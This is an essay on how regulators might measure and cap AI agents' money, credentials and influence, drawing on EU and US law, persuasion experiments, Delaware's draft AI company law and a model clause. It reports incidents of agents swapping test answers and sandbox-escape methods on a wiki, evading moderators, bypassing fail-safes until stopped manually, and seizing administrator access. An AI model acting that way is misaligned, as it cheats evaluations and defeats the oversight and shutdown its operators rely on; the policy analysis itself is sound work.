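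The minimum from logs is the only measure that can be calculated from records a regulator could obtain. The customer's message usually states the goal, and a separate record often shows whether the customer attained it, such as the payment processor's statement for a refund or the phone log for a call with a human. The logs come from the deployer's service, so the deployer is easy to find. Two assessors might still label a vague request differently or disagree about where one interaction ends and the next begins.

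Whoever writes the list of goals can manipulate the result. In June, when half of the customers' requests fail, the deployer could add eight trivial goals that always succeed, such as finding out the opening hours. Then p rises to 0.75. If an average conversation still satisfies 1.2 goals, q falls to 0.075 and the minimum returns to 2.02 bits, although nothing has improved for customers with the original requests. To prevent this, a regulator would have to publish the list for each type of service and choose the conversations itself. It should also report p separately for each goal, which would immediately reveal the missing human.

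Even then, the figure covers only the people who use one service. An agent that answered every customer perfectly would get the highest score even if it also broke into another company's servers.

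## Measuring influence over people

An AI agent can gain influence over people without acquiring money or new passwords. "Influence" can mean three things, and each needs its own measure. Reach is the number of people an agent's messages or services get to. Persuasive effect is how much those messages change what people think or do. An agent has a gatekeeping position when others need its permission to do something. The online shop's agent might send a newsletter to 4,000 subscribers, talk customers into buying a more expensive coat, and decide which suppliers can sell through the shop. It could do any one of these without the others. For example, the newsletter could reach all 4,000 subscribers without persuading any of them.

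Most formal measures of human power require predictions that aren't in any record. Reach is easier to measure, and regulators in Europe and North America already count it.

### The EU's 45 million users

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that reach 45 million monthly visitors, about 10 percent of the EU's population (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Once the European Commission designates such a service as "very large", its owner must assess and reduce the risks the service creates, submit to a yearly outside audit and share data with vetted researchers. The law allows services to grow past this threshold, but a cap could use the same count.

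On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports the companies' own figures of 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, at most 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. Roblox is only 3.6 percent over the threshold, so a small change in how users are counted could put it under. OpenAI's figure depends heavily on which users it includes. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only a portion of ChatGPT's users use the search function.

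The legal term for a user is "active recipient". According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, this covers anyone who asks a platform to host information or is exposed to information there, so someone who reads one page counts as much as someone who posts every day. A recipient must be a person or an organisation, so software doesn't count.

The law does not specify how to count recipients, and different methods can put the same site above or below the threshold. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over the adult video site Stripchat. In 2023 its owner, Technius, reported about 31 million monthly users, after removing duplicates caused by people using several devices and then subtracting another 49 percent for visitors who left after one page. The Commission replied that the count of unique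 visitors already excluded such visits, and used a figure of about 62 million. In 2024 Technius recalculated and got 37 million for the same period. Only the Commission's figure is above the threshold.

The EU's General Court upheld the designation on October 14, 2026. It held that the Commission can reject a company's figure by giving sufficient reasons, that the 2024 figure came too late to matter, and that the law is certain enough without an official counting method. Technius can still appeal. The court had already ruled in Amazon's case that the 45 million threshold is not arbitrary, according to Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA*.

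This tolerance seems reasonable when the consequence is an audit. It would be much harder to defend if a company faced a fine or a shutdown because of a count that could be off by a factor of two. The uncertainty is partly the Commission's choice, since it has the power to prescribe a method and has not used it.

### The US cap on television audiences

The United States has barred any owner of commercial television stations from reaching more than 39 percent of the country's television households, a figure Congress chose in 2004. The Federal Register (1999) defines reach as the total number of television households in a station's market, regardless of how many watch. This is potential reach, whereas the EU counts people who actually visited.

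The calculation also includes a discount for stations on UHF frequencies, which count for only half of their market's households. Suppose an owner's stations cover markets with 50 percent of US households, and UHF stations account for 30 of those 50 points. The counted reach is

20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 percent,

which is under the cap. The FCC (2016), the agency that regulates broadcasting, abolished the discount on the grounds that digital television had made it obsolete. It later brought the discount back, and it still applied in 2026. An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 percent of households.

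The FCC voted to repeal the cap on August 6, 2026. The repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027, unless a court stops it, and the agency will then review large mergers case by case (FCC (2026)). A coalition of unions and non-profits has asked a federal appeals court to suspend the repeal (TV Technology, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). The coalition argues that only Congress can remove a limit that Congress ordered. The FCC answers that Congress told it to "modify its rules", and that the power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again later.

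The cap was already weak in practice. Earlier in 2026 the FCC approved the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna. Common Dreams' *Coalition Files Emergency Motion to Stop Trump FCC* reports that Free Press, a campaign group that opposes the repeal, says the deal gives Nexstar access to 80 percent of US households. By that figure, Nexstar's counted reach would be at least 40 percent even if every station had the discount.

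The FCC repealed the limit on the grounds that the media market had changed and a fixed limit was inflexible, not because households were hard to count. But unlike a television station, an AI agent that posts on the internet has no licence, named owner or fixed market.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

The best evidence on persuasive effect comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Researchers at the University of Oxford and Britain's AISI first released the study in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

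In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between a group's average final rating and the control group's, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

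| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans had good reasons to try hard. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to do research beforehand. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

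The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

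In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

This is strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in text, but weaker evidence about persuasion outside the experiment, because few people give a campaign message 14 minutes of attention without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Reach may therefore matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

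### Why the effect has no running total

A regulator would struggle to cap an agent's total influence, calculated as the effect per conversation times the number of conversations. The main obstacle, as for the adviser in Oberman's model, is that the effect is a difference between people who talked to the agent and a control group who didn't, and a deployed agent has no control group.

Using a figure from an experiment doesn't solve this, because the figure changes with the audience. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among people who began fairly favourable. The figure also changes with the agent's instructions, its model and the length of its messages.

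The effect also fades. Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations a month for ten months, each shifting a person's attitude by 12.9 points at first. Without fading, the total is 129,000 points. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each month and reaches 1.9 points after ten months, the total just after the last batch of conversations is about 63,000. If it drops to 1.9 within the first month and stays there, the total is 30,000. The follow-up measured attitudes only once, so we don't know which pattern is right. We also don't know whether a second conversation with the same person adds to the first.

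A law requiring every deployer to measure influence would produce a great deal of data that could be used to train more persuasive models. To estimate the influence, a deployer would have to survey people before and after their conversations and keep the transcripts. AISI does not share its transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with how much each person's views changed could be used for such training.

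### The German wiki

In 2026, OpenAI's agents spent weeks on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, exchanging answers to tests they were taking and ways around their restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents chose for themselves. The figures may differ partly because they include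 different things. All three exceed a cap of 1,000, so the difference would matter only for a cap close to them, such as 16,000.

The readers are much harder to count than the edits, because an edit history records only what people or agents write. Most of the readers were other agents. The answer to how many people the agents reached depends entirely on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Reach on the wiki |
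|---|---|
| People who saw the posts, as in the EU | The moderators and probably a few others |
| Accounts that posted, as a stand-in for readers | About 3,700 |
| Everyone who could have seen the posts, as in US television | Anyone with an internet connection |

The EU's rule gives the most accurate answer, which is close to zero. A reach cap would have recorded almost nothing while thousands of agents taught one another to cheat. The number of accounts is larger but measures something else, since one agent could use several names and an agent that only read left none. The potential audience is useless because it is the same for every public web page. News reports about the posts have surely reached far more people than the posts did, so a cap would also have to exclude readers who learned of a message from somebody else.

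A cap on the number of posts would have worked much better. Fifteen thousand edits on one site is far more than any test required, and an inspector could have seen the number growing from the first week. The wiki's human moderators did notice, and they began deleting pages in June. One agent then posted a workaround for the other agents on a backup page.

It was harder to show whose agents they were. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. The researchers had a better clue: the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Even a perfect count for this wiki would have understated the deployer's total, because volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open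 web* (2026).

### Usable stand-ins for influence

| Quantity | Exact definition | Visible in records | Leads to agent and deployer | Same figure twice | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached in a month | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Subscribers, followers and contacts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Posts and messages sent | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
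| Persuasive effect | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Requests the agent decides alone | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

**People reached** comes closest of these measures to what a cap on influence is meant to limit. It works best when an outside company, such as an email provider or an advertising platform, keeps the figures. Suppose that in one month the shop's newsletter goes to 4,000 people, the agent writes to 300 customers, and an advertisement reaches 25,000 people. These groups probably overlap, but an inspector can't match people across three companies. The true total lies between 25,000, if everyone else also saw the advertisement, and 29,300, if no one was reached twice. A rule that adds the companies' figures gives 29,300. This counts some people twice, which seems acceptable for a figure that two assessors can agree on. The measure leaves out other agents, and it treats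 a glance at an advertisement like a long conversation.

Subscribers, followers and contacts are easier to count, because each service displays the list or can export it. They are an agent's closest equivalent to a television market. The count overstates influence when nobody reads a mailing list, and an agent can lower it by deleting a list before an inspection and keeping a copy elsewhere.

Counting the posts and messages an agent sends would have caught the wiki case. But the count ignores audience size, so a post that a million people read counts as one, and an agent could lower its count by merging ten messages into one long one. Limiting the number of words sent to each person per day would fix the second problem. It would also be a crude limit on persuasion, because much of the AI's advantage depended on volume. But the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater,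 and it could talk to thousands of people at once.

Persuasive effect can't be used as an outcome limit. A regulator could require a persuasiveness test before deployment, under a published protocol, but the score would describe a model with certain instructions, not the effect an agent later had on its audience.

Gatekeeping is the hardest to quantify. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. In July 2026 an EU court confirmed that Apple is one, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *EU-Gericht bestätigt Apples Status als digitaler Torwächter* (2026). The Act still presumes that a company is a gatekeeper based partly on how many consumers and business users it has, though the company can contest the presumption.

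US television has a similar problem. Cable companies need a station's permission to carry its programmes, and they expect larger station groups to charge more for it. The FCC has not put a number on that bargaining power. Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026) reports that anyone who objects to a merger on these grounds will instead have to explain why the group's stronger position would harm the public.

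The closest countable measure of an agent's influence over people is the number of people or firms whose requests it grants or refuses without a human decision. A deployer's log would usually contain this number. The count doesn't reflect whether those people had alternatives. An agent that turns away one of the shop's five suppliers does little harm if other shops would stock the goods, but an agent that screens every tenant in a small town decides who can live there. The count also leaves out decisions that nobody requested. The agents on the wiki discussed impersonating its moderators, which could have let them decide which posts stayed up.

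## Choosing the threshold, the time of measurement and the consequence

A regulator that can count something, such as an agent's money or the people its messages reach, still has to decide how much is too much, when to check, and what should happen after a breach.

### Three ways to set the number

The simplest limit is a fixed amount, such as $1,000 for every shop agent. Anyone can check it, but it may go out of date. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses fixed amounts to decide which AI systems it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and a company that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If cloud prices fell by 20 percent, a training run that costs $120 million today would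 cost $96 million, and a new system trained with the same amount of computing would no longer be covered.

A fixed amount also fits some tasks badly. A thousand dollars is generous for an agent that books hotels and far too little for one that buys a shop's winter stock. The limit could instead be a multiple of what the task needs. If a shop needs 500 dollars to start trading, a multiple of two gives a ceiling of 1,000. But the deployer knows most about what the task needs and gains from overstating it.

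Setting the ceiling from spending records instead of the deployer's word doesn't work for an agent that grows. Suppose the ceiling is twice what the shop agent spent on its latest batch of goods. Each batch sells for 1.2 times its cost, so the agent would never reach the ceiling, however rich it became. The regulator therefore has to decide how much the agent needs before the run starts and approve any increase.

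A third method sets the threshold according to how much harm a given amount of holdings could do, as the CFTC does when it caps wheat positions at about a quarter of deliverable supply. There is little evidence for setting such a threshold for AI agents. The hacker's agents that Fagerland watched used roughly 5,000 dollars' worth of tokens to compromise more than 100 websites, or less than 50 dollars each. At that rate, 1,000 dollars would pay for at least 20 break-ins, but a ceiling low enough to prevent them would also close most honest shops. Money is a poor guide to harm, since an agent can do more damage with one administrator's password than with a large bank balance. The method works better for credentials, where a regulator can reasonably set the limit for the most powerful tier at zero.

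A regulator could combine the methods by estimating the possible harm once for each type of agent, publishing a fixed limit based on that estimate, and letting deployers apply for a higher limit with records showing what their task needs.

### Harm thresholds in AI laws and bills

Several AI laws and bills already set large numerical thresholds, but these measure damage instead of holdings. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was lobbying for a federal bill under which the government could block an AI model only if it posed a risk of extreme harm. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the threshold as a foreseeable near-term risk that the model will cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its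 developer's control.

Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that no other agency could order a halt. The bill is an early private draft.

Baker Botts says the bill borrows language from California. SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, uses the same two figures and also requires the harm to come from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set the number of people at 100 or more. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

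The words "single incident" raise the problem of aggregation again. If 25,000 agents each stole $50,000, the total would be $1.25 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 25,000 separate incidents.

Applying a harm threshold means predicting damage, and two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a disaster is "foreseeable", whereas applying a cap on holdings means counting what an agent has now. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI developers have disclosed caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. Yet the agents at Hugging Face would have broken any sensible limit on credentials within days. A harm threshold seems suited to deciding whether to take the drastic step of halting a model altogether, while a cap can catch a much smaller problem in one deployment.

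### When to measure

The shop agent passes a ceiling of 1,000 dollars on day 12. If its money keeps growing at the same rate, the amount it holds when somebody notices depends on how often they check.

| Check | Date of discovery | Holdings by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every transaction | Day 12 | 1,037 dollars |
| Every 7 days | Day 14 | 1,037 dollars |
| Every 30 days | Day 30 | 3,096 dollars |
| Every 90 days | Day 90 | 118,688 dollars |

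A regulator can work out a suitable interval from the fastest growth it considers plausible. If holdings grow by a fraction g in each round of trading, and the regulator will tolerate a balance of up to m times the ceiling, the number of rounds n between checks must satisfy

(1 + g)ⁿ ≤ m.

With g = 0.2 and m = 1.5, n can be at most 2, so somebody has to check every six days. Credentials need much more frequent checks, because the agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access within hours.

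A payment processor can meter an agent's money continuously by comparing the balance with the ceiling after each transaction. But a meter covers only the accounts connected to it, and an agent that wants to hide money will use another account. Periodic audits are slower, but auditors can search more widely, for instance by asking outside services for their customer registers. The two are best used together, the meter to detect growth in connected accounts and the audits to look for accounts the meter missed.

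Some proposals for AI companies use longer intervals. A framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal published in October 2026 would require executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It would also require federal approval before high-risk systems are released.

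Testing before release measures what an agent could acquire, since it has not yet acquired anything. AISI's RepliBench (2025) tested whether models could copy themselves without human help, including whether they could obtain money and computing power, take a copy of the model's files, install it on new machines and keep it running. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, though the models struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these scores mainly illustrate the method.

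A test of this kind could help a regulator choose the ceiling and the interval between checks. An agent that can rent machines and pass identity checks unaided needs closer watching than one that can't. The test can't show whether a deployed agent is over its ceiling, because the result depends on the tools and instructions the agent had in the test.

### Requiring a minimum instead

Some writers propose a minimum amount that an agent must hold, rather than a ceiling. Their argument starts from the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell formalised decades ago. The threat of damages deters someone only up to the value of what a court can seize from them.

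Suppose the shop agent can save 600 dollars by skipping a safety check on phone chargers, but skipping it brings a 10 percent chance of a fire that does 10,000 dollars of damage. The expected damage is 1,000 dollars, so the saving isn't worth it. But if the shop is a separate company with 500 dollars, it can lose only that much. Its expected loss is 50 dollars, so skipping the check pays. The shop would need 6,000 dollars at stake for its expected loss to match the saving.

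Cowen and Pearson explore a minimum capital requirement for untethered agents, which have no traceable owner. They present it as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. They compare it with the capital rules for US banks after the 2008 financial crisis, which made banks more cautious by putting more of their shareholders' money at risk. An agent with money to lose might be more careful too. It might also behave well to earn more, since people prefer to trade with someone who keeps their promises. Even if neither motive worked, the people it harmed would have some money to claim.

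They have many doubts about the idea:

- An agent might rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it. It might also treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule.
- A very high minimum would drive activity elsewhere, and any minimum leaves money idle.
- An agent with no backer would have to earn its first capital outside the legal system in order to enter it.
- Money can't repair some harms, such as the publication of a client's psychiatric records.
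- The agents that care most about money would probably end up with most of it.

Cowen and Pearson conclude that a minimum might make a mostly well-behaved agent more careful but would be unlikely to deter a malicious one. They also consider compulsory insurance, which would spare each agent from holding enough to cover its worst accident. But premiums would have to reflect an agent's record, and an agent that can change its legal identity can leave a bad record behind.

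Broughel objects that nobody can require anything of an agent that nobody controls. In practice, the rule would apply to the businesses the agent deals with, which would be liable for serving an agent without capital. It would mostly not reach agents that don't need these businesses. Broughel still thinks that enforcement through intermediaries can be legitimate if it is open and targets conduct that nobody defends. He contrasts this with Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders.

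Broughel also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction. At one cent each, 500 transactions would cost the shop 5 dollars, while ten million would cost an abusive agent 100,000 dollars. The fee would discourage mass abuse, but it would barely affect an agent that became rich through a few large trades.

### Delaware's draft law

Delaware, where more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, has a draft law that includes a minimum. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which resembles the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose. An AI agent would manage the company, and one person or firm, called the member, would own it. AICs could exist only within a 30-month trial programme, and a committee would decide who could join. They could deal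 with other organisations but not with individual consumers.

Section 81-102 defines "adequately capitalized". As of any date on which somebody tests it, the company must be able to continue in business, have sufficient capital for what it does, and be able to pay its debts when they fall due. It must also satisfy two conditions that an accountant can calculate:

total assets > total liabilities + M
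cash and cash equivalents ≥ M

M is a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State would set. The draft gives no figure for M and sets no upper limit on what an AIC may hold.

With M at 2,000 dollars, the shop would meet these two conditions on day 30, when it has 3,096 dollars in cash and no debts. On day 28, with 2,580 dollars of goods and no cash, it would not meet the second. To keep trading as before, its owner would have to put in 2,500 dollars at the start instead of 500 and leave 2,000 of it untouched.

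The other requirements are much less exact. People can disagree about what counts as "sufficient capital" just as they do about what counts as reasonable care. Liabilities also include contingent ones, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet, and two accountants could estimate that cost very differently.

The definition of adequate capitalization matters a great deal, because the member is generally not liable for harm the AIC does while it is adequately capitalized. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. But the draft also requires the member to add money whenever the company falls below the standard, and lets the company's creditors enforce this. Suppose an AIC with 3,000 dollars causes 10 million dollars of damage. The debt would put it far below the standard, so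 a creditor could argue that the member must make up the difference. The member would reply that another clause rules out personal liability for the company's debts, including "by way of contribution". A court would have to decide which clause prevails, and so whether the member risks only the few thousand dollars of required capital or almost the full cost of the damage.

The June text was still the public version in November. Quinn (2026) reported that month, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. The state's AI Commission still had questions about it in late October, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The legislature returns in January 2027.

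#### The objections from Congress

In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, he also objected to the secrecy around the state's partnership with Norm Ai, a company that turns law into instructions for AI systems, and to the possibility that hidden interests might use the rules to shut out competitors. Comer asked for documents by November 9, and Meyer replied that he would wait for "the political winds" to die down after the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won control of the House, so Comer will lose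 the chair in January and the inquiry may not continue.

Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative in Delaware, similarly complains that the liability shield will encourage people to use riskier models. Supporters answer that the plan makes agents easier to hold to account. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that AI-run business will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Nay runs Norm Ai and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would set M, so both have an interest in the plan.

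The complaint about secrecy also applies to the draft, which would exempt the records AICs give the regulator from public disclosure. An outsider therefore couldn't check whether a company met its minimum. None of these objections concerns how much an AIC might accumulate.

### A floor and a ceiling together

A minimum and a maximum can coexist if the minimum is lower. With a minimum of 2,000 dollars and a maximum of 5,000, a debt-free shop could hold any amount in between. But as the possible harm grows, the minimum has to rise to deter carelessness, while the maximum has to fall to keep dangerous agents poor. Deterring the shop from skipping its safety check requires a minimum of 6,000 dollars, which is above the 5,000 maximum.

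The solution is to separate money the agent can lose from money it can spend. The owner could put 6,000 dollars in a locked deposit for possible victims and give the agent 1,000 dollars to trade with. Under a control test, the deposit wouldn't count as the agent's holdings. This arrangement would not satisfy the cash condition in Delaware's draft, because the draft's definition of cash excludes balances pledged as collateral or otherwise restricted. An AIC would have to keep its minimum in money the agent can spend, so any ceiling would have to be higher than that minimum.

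If a solvent deployer is liable for everything the agent does, the agent needs no minimum. The case for a minimum is strongest where the law shields the owner from liability or nobody can find the owner.

### What a ceiling costs when the task is to earn money

A ceiling on a hotel-booking agent costs its owner nothing, but a ceiling on the shop can reduce its profit. How much depends on what happens when the agent reaches 1,000 dollars. If the agent hands each surplus to the owner and keeps trading with 1,000 dollars, it earns 200 dollars in each of the six rounds after day 12.

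| Rule at 1,000 dollars | Owner's total on day 30 | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 3,096 dollars | 2,596 dollars |
| Hand over the surplus and continue | 2,237 dollars | 1,737 dollars |
| Stop buying | 1,037 dollars | 537 dollars |

Handing over the surplus costs the owner a third of the profit in the first month, and the gap widens because the agent can no longer reinvest what it earns. After 60 days the owner would have about 4,237 dollars instead of 19,169. Most real shops would lose less, because they run out of customers long before they have grown that much. Still, agents whose job is trading would need higher ceilings than other agents, and they are also the most likely to accumulate a lot.

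### What should follow a breach

**An alert** tells the deployer that the agent is near or over its limit. It causes almost no disruption and can go out early, for example at 800 dollars. It doesn't help if the deployer is pleased that the agent is accumulating money.

**A freeze on acquisition** stops the agent from buying goods, opening accounts or renting machines, but lets it deliver what customers have paid for and make refunds. Money may still arrive after the freeze begins. If the freeze begins on day 10, when the shop has 864 dollars of goods, selling them will take the balance to 1,037 dollars. The rule therefore has to forbid new commitments but allow income from earlier ones.

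**Returning the excess** works best for money. The agent can transfer a surplus to its deployer in seconds, although this barely punishes a deployer who wanted the money. Stolen money or computing power should be returned to its owner or paid for. The equivalent for a password is for the issuer to cancel it.

**Shutdown** may be necessary when an agent holds credentials it should never have had, but it is the hardest consequence to carry out well. Customers may not receive their orders, and the agent's accounts stay open. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by requiring the member to fulfil continuing duties or find somebody else who will. Applicants must also swear that they can terminate their agent, which can be difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent bypassed several fail-safes and stopped only when people intervened manually.

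Cowen and Pearson add that an agent facing shutdown has nothing left to lose, whereas a fined agent still has a reason to cooperate. Repeated shutdowns might also favour agents that are good at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the attack.

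**Liability** makes the deployer pay a fine, compensation or both. A daily penalty suits a limit on holdings, because the breach lasts until somebody corrects it. As in futures markets, the regulator shouldn't have to prove intent, because it would be very hard to show what a deployer knew about an agent working overnight. A deployer can't pay more than it owns, so one with no assets is as hard to deter as an agent with none.

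These consequences can apply in sequence. If an agent acquires too much money, an alert, a freeze and a few days to return the surplus would usually be enough, with a penalty if the deployer does nothing. If an agent obtains an administrator's key to somebody else's system, the freeze and the cancellation of the key should be immediate, because a few days would be too long to wait.

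## Writing the clause and testing it on difficult cases

The clause below illustrates a cap on what the online shop's agent may hold. No legislature or regulator has adopted it. It is meant to keep the agent from having more than about 1,000 dollars to use at any moment, or more access than the shop needs, unless a person has agreed. As before, credentials in tier 2 can act in an account's own name, those in tier 3 can move money, and those in tier 4 can control machines or other credentials.

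1. *Limits.* The deployer must keep the agent's holdings within 1,000 dollars of money and goods, 15 accounts, 20 credentials in tier 2, five in tier 3, and computing capacity of 100 trillion operations per second. The agent may hold a tier 4 credential only if the deployer has approved it in writing.
2. *Control.* An asset counts if the agent can use or dispose of it, alone or through others who act on its instructions, whoever owns it.
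3. *Connected agents.* The deployer must add together the holdings of the agent, its copies, its sub-agents and any other agent it can direct or whose assets it can use. Each asset counts once.
4. *Valuation.* Money counts at face value, unused credit in full, and goods at cost. Foreign currency and crypto tokens count at the price that a source named by the regulator publishes for noon that day.
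5. *Measurement.* The limits apply to what the agent holds at midnight on the last day of each month.
6. *Exemption.* Up to 600 dollars of customers' refundable deposits do not count while they stay in a separate account labelled as theirs.
7. *Records.* The deployer must keep records of every holding and every change in it for two years, and show them to the regulator on request.
8. *Breach.* While the agent is over a limit, it must make no new commitments, and the deployer must pay 100 dollars a day, whether or not it knew. The deployer must have the issuer cancel any unapproved tier 4 credential at once.

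With 3,096 dollars in cash and 400 dollars of unused credit on day 30, the shop would be 2,496 dollars over the first limit.

### The choices behind the clause

Several parts of the clause follow Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a US benefit for people with little money who are elderly, blind or disabled. SSI already limits what a recipient may hold. The Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Resources* (2026) gives the limit as $2,000 for an individual and $3,000 for a couple, and the count includes bank accounts, shares and digital wallets. Anyone over the limit at the start of a month gets no benefit for that month.

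The 1,000-dollar limit is twice the shop's starting money. Using a fixed figure means that how much the agent needs is decided before it starts. A successful agent could easily reach this limit. In *MerchantBench* (2026), agents run a simulated online store for a year, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Plus finished with average net assets of about 21,000 yuan in one agent program and 29,000 in another. The other limits allow everything the shop had on day 30, if its owner approves the three tier 4 credentials. Caps on people reached or on irreversible changes would need a separate clause, because they count events over a period.

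The Social Security Administration's *Resources and Exclusions* (1975) treats property as a resource if its owner has the "right, authority or power to liquidate" it. The model clause also looks at the power to liquidate but doesn't require ownership. It counts the full balance of any bank account if the agent has the owner's password, since the bank can't tell such an agent from its customer. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup all said they would not let outside agents log in with customers' passwords, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Some still allow connections that show a balance but can't move money, and the clause would not count a balance the agent can only read.

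Counting the holdings of connected agents together matters for real shops as well as for hypothetical swarms of sub-agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs runs its shops and cafés with a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a budget rule under which the amounts an agent delegates can never exceed its own. But these contracts cap what agents consume, and sub-agents can also acquire holdings from outside. An inspector therefore has to check what each sub-agent has now as well as what its parent gave it.

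The valuation rule resembles the scoring in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which adds cash, takings still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. The results show why stock has to count. Among the runs of the two best models, only one finished with more cash than the starting 500 dollars, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

Measuring once a month takes a small deployer little work, and SSI also measures monthly. The exemption for deposits has a ceiling because the agent could still spend them, and it requires a separate account because mixed money is hard to trace. SSI lets people mix some kinds of exempt cash with their own, but any exempt cash they can no longer identify counts toward the limit.

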